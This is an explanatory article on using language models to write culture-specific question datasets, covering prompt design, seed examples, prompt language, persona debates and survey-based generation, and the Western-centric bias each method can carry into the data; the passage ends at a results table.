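# Generating culture-specific questions and answers with language models, and the Western-centric bias the data inherits

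## What culture-specific question data is and why models are asked to write it

Culture-specific question data consists of questions whose right answers depend on how people in a particular place or community live. Examples include questions about what people serve at a wedding or what counts as rude on a bus. Researchers use this data to test and train large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The field is young and active. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers in March 2026 for "culture" or "cultural" and found more than 700 papers from the previous two years.

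Writing such questions takes people who know the culture, and they must be paid and are sometimes hard to find. So researchers increasingly ask a language model, called the generator, to write the questions, the answers or both. But generators learn mostly from English and Western text, and can produce a thousand fluent questions about Indonesia that still reflect an outsider's perspective.

### The parts of an item

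An item is one finished entry in a dataset. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,227 items about 45 countries and regions. One is about the Singaporean habit of leaving a packet of tissues on a seat to reserve it.

| Part | In this item |
|---|---|
| Question | What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats? |
| Options | Tissue packet, wallet, sunglasses, book |
| Label (the answer on record as correct) | Tissue packet |
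| Topic | Everyday behaviour in public |
| Setting | Singapore, anywhere that people compete for seats |

If the wrong options in a multiple-choice question plainly belong to some other country, a model can pick the right one without knowing the custom. Chiu and colleagues checked for this by ignoring the questions and choosing, for each item, the option whose numerical representation was closest to that of the culture's name. This method got 40% of the items right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

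Some datasets replace the question with a short statement of a norm. In the Iranian dataset that Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) describe in *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?*, one item reads "Distributing votive food offerings", with a mosque as the setting and a Muslim as the person acting. Each item is labelled Expected, Normal or Taboo, and this one is Normal. The label can depend on the setting and the person. According to the dataset, singing loudly and dancing in a bazaar is normal for men in Iran and taboo for women. Saffari and colleagues also record whether each label would change outside Iran, which it would for 44.1% of their 1,699 items.

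### Testing and training

Researchers can use an item to test a model, by asking it the question and comparing its answer with the label, or to train a model, which then learns to give the label as its answer. A wrong label can make the test score inaccurate or teach the model a wrong answer.

In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write questions about Indonesia. One generated question asks which dance is traditional in Bali. The options include both Pendet and Kecak, but GPT-4 Turbo marked only Kecak as correct, while a human-written item in the same study gives Pendet as the answer to nearly the same question. If the generated question is used in a test, a model that picks Pendet loses a point, and its score slightly understates what it knows. Researchers who notice the error can delete the question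 and recompute the scores. Training on the question is harder to correct, because it pushes a model away from a correct answer, and the model carries the mistake into conversations with users who don't know the dataset exists. Deleting the question afterwards does not undo that. Putri and colleagues therefore reserve their directly generated questions for testing, and they warn that training on the questions they adapted from English, especially the Sundanese ones, risks spreading errors.

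Chiu and colleagues point out that a test generated by a language model may repeat the bias it is meant to measure. A model that has not learned about the tissue-packet habit will not write a question about it, so the test scores will not reveal the gap.

### Four ways to get the questions

People raised in a culture are the obvious source of questions about it. For *BLEnD* (2024), Myung, Lee and colleagues collected questions about food, family, school, work and leisure from at least two native annotators per country or region, then gathered five people's answers to each question in each of 16 places. This method captures details that people rarely write down, such as what preschool children eat as a snack, but it is slow. For half of the 16 places, crowdsourcing platforms had no suitable people, so the researchers had to recruit them directly. It is also expensive to scale. Putri and colleagues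 spent over $3,000 on 2,997 human-written questions in Indonesian and Sundanese, a language of western Java with 34 million speakers, and Indonesia has more than 700 languages.

Translation costs much less, because the questions already exist in English, but a translated question keeps its cultural frame, the assumptions about what is normal, notable or worth asking. CommonsenseQA, an English dataset that Talmor and colleagues released in 2019, holds about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on what its crowdworkers took to be common knowledge. Many of them, as Putri and colleagues note, involve snow or winter sports, which mean little in a tropical country with two seasons, and the people and places in them are mostly American. One asks which state contains the city of Roanoke, in the Blue Ridge Mountains. Even a flawless Indonesian translation of that question tests knowledge of American geography.

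Academic tests have the same problem. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 questions from MMLU, a widely used English test that covers 57 school and professional subjects. The annotators judged that 28% required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Of the questions that required knowledge of one culture, 86.5% were about a Western culture. Translators for *Uhura* (2024), a benchmark for African languages, reported similar problems in well-known English tests, along with negative portrayals of Africa.

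Translated tests can still be useful. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on translated MMLU questions and on tests written natively in five Nordic and Baltic languages, then compared the model rankings from the two kinds of test. Agreement reached 0.89 (1 would be an identical order) where the native test covered ordinary curriculum subjects, and fell to 0.51 for facts about Sweden. The Swedish test was also the only one without answer options, which may account for part of the drop. Still, translation is probably fine for physics questions and more of a concern for questions about manners.

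Researchers can also collect questions that already exist in the target language. *INCLUDE* (2024) holds 197,243 question-answer pairs from more than 1,926 exams in 44 languages, including driving and marine licence tests. Local people wrote these questions for local purposes, so they reflect a local point of view. But exams cover what an authority wants candidates to know, which leaves out everyday customs such as what people eat on birthdays. Web sources have a different gap, since Reddit, X and Wikipedia mostly reflect users who are Western, male, urban and comfortable online, according to *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025).

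The remaining method is generation, which in principle can produce questions on any subject, in any language the model can write, and in whatever quantity the budget allows. The model may rewrite existing items to suit the new culture (adaptation) or write new ones from scratch (direct generation). Generation is most appealing where the alternatives fail, as in Sundanese, which had no commonsense question dataset before Putri and colleagues began their work. Researchers rarely rely on the model alone, however. Chakraborty and colleagues annotated 378 papers and found that most datasets combine several methods, and that one of the two dominant combinations pairs a language model with human input, social theory or existing text. In a typical case, Saffari and colleagues used a model to generate 2,100 norms, and three native speakers then removed the irrelevant, repetitive and nonsensical ones,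 leaving 1,500.

### Where a generator's habits come from

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, the model's internal numbers are adjusted slightly to make the correct piece more probable. The model learns to produce text that resembles its training text, both in the facts it states and in how often it mentions things. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the narrowness of current models to imbalances in the training text, which mentions Christmas far more often than Diwali and New York far more often than Nairobi. A request for "a family holiday" that names no country will tend to produce whichever holiday the text mentioned most.

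The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give the model example instructions with good responses and adjust its numbers to make those responses more probable. This stage uses far less text, but it strongly influences how the model answers, including its tone and what it treats as a sensible default. Developers usually add culture-specific training items here, and supervised fine-tuning was by far the most common training method that Chakraborty and colleagues catalogued. If a generator wrote the items, the model trained on them learns some of the generator's habits along with the facts.

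A prompt is the text that the model has to continue, and it doesn't change the model's weights. In few-shot prompting, researchers put a few finished items, called seed examples, into the prompt, so that the most likely continuation is another item of the same form on a similar subject. Saffari and colleagues used three seed examples, one for each label, supplied by two native Farsi speakers. They also added a list of settings, some general and some specifically Iranian, such as mosques. Prompts like this can elicit knowledge that would otherwise be left out in favor of more common material, but if the training text never mentioned a custom, the prompt has to supply the information.

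### Three kinds of fault

Suppose a generator writes an item asking what many people in Japan eat on New Year's Eve, and records the label as *zōni*, a soup with rice cakes. (This item and the next two are invented.) The label is factually wrong, because *zōni* is a New Year's Day dish and the customary dish on New Year's Eve is buckwheat noodles. Anyone who grew up in Japan would catch the mistake, and others could find it by checking a decent reference book.

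A reference book is less useful for checking an item that asks what a Japanese office worker does after work and gives "goes drinking with the boss" as the correct answer. A reader can confirm in the book that the custom exists, but the item is still a stereotype, a generalisation about a group that is oversimplified or applied too widely, even if partly true. The question needs rewording because it treats something that some office workers do on some evenings as a trait of all of them.

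Another item might ask what people in Japan remove before they enter a home. The label, shoes, is correct and insults nobody, but hardly anyone in Japan would think to ask the question. The habit stands out only to someone from a place where people keep their shoes on indoors, so the question reflects an outsider's perspective. Someone raised in Japan might instead ask which way the shoes should point once they are off (towards the door). This fault is the easiest to miss because a reviewer who checks labels one by one will pass every such item.

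Counting questions per country does not show how much of each culture they cover. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of test datasets, reports that one dataset had 128 questions related to Colombia and 234 from all other parts of the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to the audit, the Colombia questions covered only a narrow range of what there is to know about the country. A better check starts from what people find important. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) does this with open-ended survey answers from nine countries, in which respondents named what matters most in their culture.

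### "Culture" usually means "country"

All three invented items treat Japan as one culture, and most real datasets treat countries the same way. Myung and colleagues observe that research on models' cultural knowledge is mostly done at the national level, and *Cultural Authenticity* describes grouping by country as the norm. Other studies use language, region or demographic group as a proxy for culture, and Chakraborty and colleagues caution that these proxies capture different things. Country is a practical choice because recruitment platforms can filter people by nationality and a prompt can name a country in one word.

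Equating nation with culture hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within a country, overlooks culture shared across borders, and leaves no room for people who live abroad. AlKhamissi and colleagues judged that six of the 20 benchmarks they reviewed do this, including one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Using language instead does not solve the problem. *BLEnD* treats North and South Korea separately although both speak Korean, and in its 2024 tests GPT-4 scored 31.63 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) adds that a test may look cross-cultural but cover only a narrow part of culture, such as national trivia.

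AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the country as a category, but as one layer among several. Some datasets already record other layers. In the Iranian norms data, 522 of the 1,699 items specify who is acting as well as where, most often by gender or religion.

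## Writing the prompt: instructions, examples and language

Saffari and colleagues published their full generation prompt for the Iranian norms dataset, which makes it a good example of how researchers build one. *PSN* (Saffari, Shafiei and Pierri, 2024), a companion paper on the same data, explains some of the choices behind the prompt. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, but prompts still have much the same parts: a description of the task, definitions, a list of subjects, some finished examples and a request for a certain number of items.

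### From the prompt to the finished set

The instructions are in English. They ask for a dataset of Iranian social norms with four columns and explain what belongs in each.

| Column | What the generator should write | A published entry |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The behaviour or expectation, in a few words | Showing respect toward elders |
| Environment | The setting where it usually applies | Grandmother's home |
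| Context | The people, the occasion and other circumstances | A youth conversing with grandmother |
| Label | Expected, Normal or Taboo | Expected |

Saffari and colleagues chose three labels because two would oversimplify and a longer scale would be ambiguous. Expected means widely accepted and in line with Iranian norms, Normal means tolerated and permissible but not necessarily common or preferred, and Taboo means uncommon, atypical and contrary to prevalent norms. These definitions mix how often people do something with how they judge it. For example, a hobby that hardly anyone in Iran has but nobody minds could be labelled Normal or Taboo.

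Models have trouble with the middle label, Normal. In one test, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly the same definitions and asked how someone from Iran would label each norm. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.735 on Expected norms and 0.123 on Normal ones. A generator that uses these definitions may well have the same difficulty, so its Normal labels probably need the most checking.

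The prompt then lists about 40 settings in Farsi, including a mosque, a cinema, a zoo, the metro, a clinic and the desert, along with occasions such as Ramadan and Nowruz, the Iranian new year. The list keeps the generator from returning to the same few places. Nearly all the settings are public, though, and the closest to ordinary home life is a family party. The generator could go beyond the list, and the version of the dataset in *PSN* has 334 different settings, including grandmother's home.

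The three seed examples are also in Farsi. They describe a woman walking down a city street in a headscarf (Expected), a group of friends drinking alcohol openly in a restaurant (Taboo), and a couple hugging in a park.

The prompt ends with a request for 20 norms in Farsi, with a vertical bar between columns so that a program can split them. At 20 a time, 2,100 norms take at least 105 requests, and a generator that gets the same prompt 105 times will repeat itself. So the researchers varied the prompt with three extra notes. In one, they asked for Expected norms, including some that "may not be good" but are common, presumably to stop the generator from listing only admirable customs. In the second, they asked for norms whose label changes with the setting, and in the third, for norms that are "surprising to people from other countries".

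To choose a generator, two native experts read 100 samples from ChatGPT 3.5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and judged Claude's the most attuned to Iran. The comparison was qualitative and the models are now long out of date, so it doesn't show which model to use today. The procedure is still worth copying, since reading 100 samples takes little time and can save a team from generating thousands of poor ones.

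Native speakers then rejected 29% of the norms that Claude wrote, and later additions brought the set to its final 1,699. Only 44.1% of these are specific to Iran, and Saffari and colleagues acknowledge that some of those may hold in other countries too. Although the prompt was entirely about Iran, more than half of the norms in the dataset would carry the same label in most places.

Iranian life has plenty in common with life elsewhere, so a description of it can include widely shared norms. These norms are less useful in a test, because a model can label them correctly without knowing anything about Iran. Saffari and colleagues found that models did significantly worse on the Iran-specific norms, so a score over the whole set overstates how well they know what is specific to Iran.

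### What the wording invites

In few-shot prompting, the model imitates the examples it is given, and traces of the prompt turn up in the dataset. *PSN* prints three sample entries. One is about respect for elders, which the prompt also uses as its example of a norm. Another, about a young couple's public affection in a park, is very close to one of the seeds. Three entries that the researchers picked as illustrations can't show how common this overlap is, but they suggest that the choice of examples deserves some care.

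All three seeds concern matters regulated by Iranian law and often mentioned in foreign news about Iran. An Iranian with no foreign reader in mind might well have chosen another subject, such as *taarof*, the etiquette of offering things and politely declining them. If the generator imitates the seeds' subject as well as their form, it will produce more questions about headscarves and alcohol and fewer about everyday etiquette.

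The note about surprise has the same effect. The generator has to decide what would surprise people from other countries, but the prompt doesn't name those countries, so a model that learned mostly from English and Western text will probably compare Iran with the West. The request also excludes customs that are important in Iran but would surprise nobody abroad.

Both points are inferences from the wording, not measured effects, and there are arguments on the other side. Native speakers supplied the seeds, and they may have chosen clear-cut cases because these teach the labels best. Surprising norms also make better test items than widely shared ones. And if the request for surprise had dominated the output, probably more than 44.1% of the norms would have been specific to Iran. An easy, direct test would be to generate the same number of norms with and without the note, mix them, and ask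 people in Iran which ones they would never have thought to mention. Saffari and colleagues warn that their norms may differ from those a human expert would choose, because of bias in the model or in the prompt's design.

*Cultural Authenticity* makes the concern more plausible. It compared models' descriptions of cultures with what people in those cultures said mattered to them, and found that the models gave too much weight to the exotic, such as religious rituals and fashion, which it calls a tourist's gaze. If models already lean that way, asking them for something surprising is unlikely to correct it.

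Like the Iranian prompt, the question-writing prompt in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) defines its questions by reference to an outsider. It calls for questions that are "easy to answer incorrectly" for someone unfamiliar with the culture. But this generator had to draw each question from a document, which limits how far it can stray from the source to make a question difficult.

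### "In your region"

*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset about everyday life in India, built to test whether people in five parts of the country would answer the same questions differently (mostly they did). The questions therefore had to make sense in all five parts and not hint at an answer.

Their prompt tells GPT-4 to write open-ended questions about what a person in the culture would be expected to know. It rules out trivia, personal preferences and niche cases, as well as nouns or other clues that point to a particular region. Every question must begin with "In your region". Each request also contains a topic, its definition, and three to eight example questions written by the researchers, and asks for 20 to 25 more. For the topic of receiving visitors, one example asks what people do first when they enter someone's house, and another asks how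 a guest from out of town gets from the station or airport to the host's home.

The opening phrase, "In your region", addresses the question to someone who lives there and doesn't need an explanation of what makes the place unusual. The airport question, for example, is about something that any family with relatives in another city has to deal with and that no guidebook would cover. This account of the phrase's effect is again a judgement about wording, as Madhusudan and colleagues did not compare their prompt with one that lacked the phrase.

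The prompt also instructs GPT-4 not to supply answers, so people have to provide all of them. In the Iranian dataset, a single request produced both the norm and its label, so the model could get either wrong. With this prompt, gaps in GPT-4's information about India could affect which questions it generated but could not add false answers to the dataset.

Even with instructions like these, the researchers reviewed every question by hand to remove ambiguity, repetition and questions about institutional facts such as government policy, which left 611 questions. One of those is whether tinted car windows are allowed, which is surely a matter of law, and the answer was the same for all five regions. Three of the researchers' six examples about receiving visitors also use the word "traditional" or "traditionally", which encourages questions about older customs over current ones.

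An earlier step shows how readily a generator picks up material from its prompt. To get topics, the researchers gave GPT-4 definitions from the *Outline of Cultural Materials*, a classification that anthropologists use to index societies around the world. This prompt did not mention India. GPT-4's suggestions included "Potlatch Practices" (a potlatch is a gift-giving feast of Indigenous peoples on the Pacific coast of North America) and "Understanding Intertribal Sign Languages", presumably because the definitions refer to both, but the researchers kept neither topic.

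A question that doesn't name a place needs one before a model can answer it about a particular region. Madhusudan and colleagues added the region after writing their questions, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" This works because they wrote the questions with India in mind. Inserting a country's name into a question written about another country is riskier. Saffari and colleagues found that *BLEnD*, whose questions came from people rather than a model, includes "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in Iran?", which assumes that Iranians celebrate Thanksgiving.

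*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues for leaving the country out of the test as well, because models can rely on the name as a cue. When the question is "What is the nuclear family?" and no country is named, the answer shows which kind of family the model assumes. This works for measuring a model's defaults but not for testing its knowledge, because the question has no single right answer unless it specifies a place.

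### English or the local language

Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, found that prompts in English usually worked best, although they had expected the local language to do so. For questions about Egypt, for example, Arabic seems the natural choice, since people who live in the region wrote most of the Arabic text that a model learns from.

GPT-4o wrote "if–then" statements about daily life in China, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan and England, such as what a guest does after receiving a gift. Its instructions were to write as many as possible on each of 65 subjects, from breakfast to inheritance. Over three further rounds, it was given statements it had already written and told to add the steps in between and the steps that would come next, which produced chains of actions. The process was run in English for every country and again in the local language for the four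 outside England, using prompts translated by native speakers. For those four countries, GPT-4o wrote 28,670 usable statements in English and 16,709 in the local languages.

Two native speakers per country then judged whether each statement in a sample was correct and whether it was specific to the country rather than true almost anywhere. They also judged whether each of 50 chains made sense from beginning to end. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, with English first and the local language second.

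| Country | Specific to the country | Correct | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80.8 / 59.1 | 86.9 / 85.2 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
| Egypt | 56.9 / 13.4 | 89.2 / 82.8 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Japan | 72.7 / 55.9 | 88.3 / 83.4 | 42.9 / 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 40.0 / 42.1 | 81.0 / 70.7 | 72.2 / 73.9 |

English did better on correctness everywhere. It also did better on the other two measures, except in Indonesia, where Indonesian was slightly better on both, and Japan, where the Japanese chains were much more coherent. The English chains about Japan averaged 18 steps and the Japanese ones four, so the English ones had more chances to go wrong. But the English chains about Egypt were almost as long and nearly all were coherent, so length can't be the whole explanation.

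Tonga and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had too little training text in the local languages. Egypt may have another explanation, because the Arabic statements were nearly as accurate as the English ones but far fewer were specific to Egypt. Someone writing in English about breakfast in Cairo is usually explaining it to foreigners and picks out what is distinctive. Someone writing in Arabic has no reason to, so the Arabic statements may have scored badly because they described ordinary life as the people living it see it. The result for England is consistent with this, since 96.6% of the English statements about England were correct but only 40% seemed specific to the country. If so, the measure partly reflects how far a statement takes an outsider's perspective, and a team that picks English because of it may get more of the shoes-at-the-door type of question.

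In a small check for stereotypes in the same study, two native speakers per country read 30 statements about weddings and death in each language and marked any that made overly general or unfair assumptions. They marked none for China in either language. The rates for Egypt were zero in English and 3.3% in Arabic, and those for Indonesia were 1.7% and 5.0%. Japan had the highest rates, with 8.3% in English (5 of 60 judgements) and 20% in Japanese (12 of 60). These results count somewhat against the idea that English brings in more clichés. But 30 statements on two subjects are too few to settle the question, as Tonga and colleagues acknowledge, and a statement can reflect an outsider's view without being a stereotype. Many of GPT-4o's statements also contained hedges like "might", which make them harder to fault.

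The researchers also tested whether the statements help other models. They added some of them to the prompts of 12 smaller models and tested these models on Indonesian and Arab culture. When the test questions were in English, statements in the local language helped slightly more than English ones. On the Indonesian test, for example, local-language statements raised accuracy by 1.0 point on average, and English ones by 0.8. When the questions were in Indonesian or Arabic, English statements helped slightly more. These differences are too small to conclude that either language works better.

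In most other research on prompt language, models answer questions about a culture rather than write them, and the results conflict. In *CulturALL* (2026), accuracy was 8.08 points higher with the original local-language questions than with English translations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a more modest gain. When models predicted how people in different societies rate everyday behaviour, their predictions varied too little between societies, and prompting in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of that shortfall. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), by contrast, nearly all of the 26 models matched local values less well in Arabic, Persian and Turkish than in English, including models specialised in Arabic.

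One reason for the conflict is that changing the language tests two abilities at once, knowledge of the culture and command of the language. *The Alignment Veto* could not separate them, but *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) scored each one for Igbo, a language of southeastern Nigeria. For six of eight models, switching from English to Igbo made no significant difference to cultural knowledge, which was already poor in English, while five models wrote noticeably worse. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more cultural knowledge in Igbo. Prompting in a language with little text online may therefore make the writing clumsier without adding any facts.

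Which language works better also depends on the country. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested cultural sensitivity in seven countries and found almost identical averages, 47.48% in the local language and 47.54% in English. But the local language did better for Spain, France and Germany, and English did better for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan. The suggested reason is that much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing and academic area studies, is in English. Seven countries and gaps of a few points are weak evidence. If the explanation is right, though, English works well for Korea partly because foreigners have written so much about it, so English prompts may produce questions a foreigner would ask rather than ones a Korean would.

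It is wiser to test prompt languages than to choose one on principle. A team can generate a hundred items in each language and have people from the culture compare them, much as Saffari and colleagues did with their three models. These reviewers should judge whether the questions are worth asking as well as whether they are correct.

### Assigned roles and debating agents

Researchers can also assign the model a persona. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has five copies of a model each play a character from a different part of the world. The Western character is an urban planner in Amsterdam who cycles to work, and the others are a computer science student from Guangzhou, a public health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each answers a question, such as what to cook for guests. In a second round,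 they read one another's answers and revise their own to emphasize common ground. A model then merges the results into one reply.

To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues wrote 100 everyday questions in Chinese and English that name no culture, and had eight models judge whether each answer favoured a particular culture. With GPT-4o answering in English, the average share of answers without a cultural bias rose from 47.6% to 57.6%. When a panel of judges with cultural roles of their own voted instead, the share rose from 69% to 86%, though the panel counted any tie involving "no bias" as "no bias".

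With the same questions in Chinese, ordinary prompting and two other standard methods gave answers that leaned towards East Asia 38% to 48% of the time and towards the West 8% to 14% of the time. Changing the language alone had mostly replaced a Western default with an East Asian one. The debate cut the East Asian share to about 20%.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. For GPT-4o's English answers, one judge rated 99% free of bias with or without the debate, another rated about 10% free of bias either way, and a third rated the answers worse with the debate. Tan and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so chance may account for some of the differences. They also tested variants of the method with one of the judges. The full version scored 80%, compared with 59% without the characters and 53% with a single round. Three rounds scored 64%, perhaps because the third removed too much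 detail.

The characters seem to have added new material, but it came from their own countries. In the published example, the debate added *mansaf* and *ugali*, dishes that GPT-4o's direct answer had left out. *Mansaf* is the national dish of Jordan and *ugali* is a staple in Kenya, and two of the five characters live in those countries. Cultures that no character represents may gain nothing. The character descriptions also contain generalisations. Only the Western character has "rational analysis" among its values, while the Middle Eastern character's values include family honour, tradition and religious duty. A model that writes questions in these roles would start from a stereotype supplied by its prompt.

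Whether a role works as intended also depends on the model and on how the role is described. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared giving a model a persona with having it write in the local language, using 600 requests for personal advice in 12 languages. The effects on style varied substantially between models. In the study of everyday norms, asking GPT-5 about a society's students instead of its general population changed its estimates considerably. In *The Alignment Veto*, switching to the local language made models refuse less often when they played a local person and more often when they described local people from outside. This could matter when generating items about taboos, because refusals leave sensitive customs out of the data.

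Tan and colleagues tested their method on answers, and it would need changes before it could generate questions about a single culture. In the second round, the characters are told to look for common ground and turn cultural details into general principles, but a culture-specific item needs to keep those details. The first round is more promising, and the researchers used something like it to screen their own questions. They had GPT-4o answer each candidate question from five cultural perspectives and dropped those whose answers were much the same. A team writing about Kenya could use this filter to remove questions that would suit any country. However, if the model's training data didn't cover how a custom works in Kenya, the model will give the Kenyan character a generic answer and the filter will drop a good question.

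## Choosing the seeds

Assigning a model a role adds little to what it learned in training, but seeds can supply new material. Seed examples, which the generator imitates, mainly set the form and tone of the output. Seed content, such as a concept, a survey question or a short passage, provides the topic.

A prompt template in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) has separate slots for reference text, which the new items must follow strictly, and sample items, which guide the style. If a prompt contains only examples, the generator may take its subjects from them as well as its style. This may have happened with the headscarf and alcohol seeds in the Iranian prompt.

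### From a hundred stereotypes to eighty thousand

*SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to build a long list of stereotypes from around the world, so that developers could test whether their models rely on them. Models' tendency to repeat stereotypes is useful here. The researchers collected 100 known stereotypes about nationalities, each pairing a group with a trait, such as "French" and "intelligent". They put two at a time into a prompt, and the model generated more in the same form.

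A hundred seeds can form 4,950 pairs. Jha and colleagues used each pair in both orders and ran every prompt five times, which comes to 49,500 runs. Their models were T0, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3, all long out of date. Together with smaller seed sets about Indian and US states, the hundred seeds yielded 80,977 distinct candidates.

In a smaller trial, they varied the number of examples in the prompt.

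| Examples in the prompt | Candidates | Groups | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,459 | 395 | 428 |
| 2 | 3,197 | 303 | 626 |
| 3 | 2,804 | 277 | 487 |
| 4 | 2,573 | 195 | 422 |
| 5 | 2,409 | 235 | 487 |

Prompts with five examples produced 30% fewer candidates than prompts with one, and those candidates covered far fewer groups. Jha and colleagues think extra examples constrain the model. They chose two, which gave the widest range of traits. Two may not be the best number for a current model, but the trial is easy to repeat because it took only 500 prompts per setting.

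People hired to write questions also copy the examples they see. *LINGO* (2023) reports that in the instructions for DROP, an English reading test written by crowdworkers, 70% of the example questions began with "How many" and a unit such as yards or points. About 62% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote began the same way.

Seventy of the 100 seeds for *SeeGULL* came from a study published in 1951, in which Australians, Americans and people from six Western European countries described various nations. Most of the seeds therefore reflected what Westerners around 1950 thought of other people and of one another. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the seeds skewed the output, but they did not compare a different set, so the size of the skew is unknown.

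Three raters living in the region concerned said whether they knew each of the top-ranked candidates as a common stereotype, whether or not they agreed with it. Three more raters, who identified with the region but lived in North America, answered the same question. All three in North America knew "good at cricket" as a stereotype of Sri Lankans, but none of the three in South Asia did. "Seafarer", for the Portuguese, was familiar in Europe but not in North America. Of the stereotypes that at least two raters in a group recognised, at least 10% were known only outside the region.

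The raters inside a region did not always come from the country in question. India is the only South Asian country on the list of rater locations, so people in India decided whether a stereotype about Sri Lankans was current in the region. Ratings also cannot add subjects that are missing from both the seeds and the model's output. *UPDESH* (2025), which describes training data for 13 Indic languages, recommends that native speakers help choose the seeds as well as judge the output.

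### Survey questions as seed content

The World Values Survey is a poll in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions about politics, religion, work and family. These existing answers from real people are a great advantage for anyone generating cultural data.

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) selected 50 of the survey's 294 questions and used GPT-4 to reword them. One is whether people agree that a main goal in their life has been to make their parents proud. GPT-4 first varied the sentence structure, then suggested synonyms for individual words. A program dropped any version whose numerical representation was too far from the original's. With five structures per question and two versions of each, the 50 questions produced 500 more. Each rewording kept the original question's label, which was the average answer in a given country, such as "strongly agree".

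This method keeps the generator away from the answers because Li and colleagues expected a model that wrote cultural data freely to introduce its own bias. But an original answer can only be reused if the reworded question still means the same thing. One of their published rewordings talks about bringing "vanity" to one's parents, which someone who wants to make their parents proud has not agreed to. Such errors were probably uncommon, since 50 people with a strong background in English gave a sample of rewordings an average of 4.60 out of 5 for similarity to the originals. GPT-4 rated the same sample 4.99.

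Rewording also adds no new subjects. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the data, its results on most tests improved as the number of generated questions rose to 500, but fell on all of them at 1,000. The researchers suggest that the model had by then learned what it could from the seeds and was starting to memorise them.

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, turned each question into a conversation to try to get more out of it. It took about 4,100 seeds from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's polls. GPT-3.5 played two characters who discussed each question. One was always Lily, who represented English-speaking culture, and the other came from a target culture, such as Abdul for Arabic culture. GPT-4 then extracted the opinions attributed to the target culture, checked them against the survey answer, and rewrote those that contradicted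 it. Removing near-duplicates left 41,000 items.

The prompt included the survey answer and an instruction that the characters stick to it. Without this instruction, Abdul expressed opinions that contradicted those of Arab respondents. The seed was therefore essential, because the model could not be relied on to reproduce the opinions of people in the target culture.

A survey answer records only an opinion, however, so the model has to make up the reasons. A respondent ticks "strongly agree" without explaining why, but the generated answer adds that pleasing one's parents and elders is a sign of respect and love. Many people may well feel that way, but no respondent said so, and the check against the survey cannot catch a false reason attached to the right answer. The process also turns a majority opinion into a trait of the whole group. One extracted statement begins "The Arabian equates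 their parents' happiness", even though members of the group gave different answers.

Lily's presence in the conversations may also bias the data. For CulturePark, Li and colleagues chose an English character because models play roles best in English, and they mostly paired her with a foreigner because two characters from the same culture tended to produce less varied conversations. So Abdul usually explains his culture to an outsider. This probably favours whatever differs from life in English-speaking countries, although the researchers did not test this.

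### What a survey leaves out

*Self-Alignment* (2024) lists the 13 categories of questions in the World Values Survey, which include corruption, migration, security, economic values, religious values and political participation. None is about food, manners, festivals or jokes. *CultureLLM* used seven of the categories, and its seeds include eight questions about the effects of immigration and seven about crime and disorder in the neighbourhood.

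The gap exists because the survey is designed to compare countries, so every question has to make sense in all of them. The survey can show that Iranians and Brazilians answer a shared question differently, but it can't include a question about Iranian *taarof* etiquette, which would mean nothing to respondents in Brazil. Conversation does not fill the gap either. Customs made up only 10.78% of the *CulturePark* data, compared with 59.68% for beliefs and 29.54% for norms.

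Averaging answers removes further detail. Both projects define cultures by language, and *CultureLLM* combined the answers from Jordan and Iraq into one Arabic label and those from Mexico and Argentina into one Spanish label. Li and colleagues checked by hand that the countries' answers were consistent, but this check would not reveal differences within a country.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (*From Surveys to Narratives*, 2025) tested whether survey data teaches a model anything distinctive about a culture. They trained a separate version of a model for each of ten cultures, then had every version identify offensive language in texts from all ten. If the Korean training data captured something particular to Korea, the Korean version should do best on the Korean texts. They divided each version's score on its own culture's texts by the best score any version got on those texts, then averaged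 the ten results. A value of 1 means every version was the best on its own culture.

They repeated the test after adding Wikipedia articles about each culture, or everyday situations from NormAd, a collection of social norms.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
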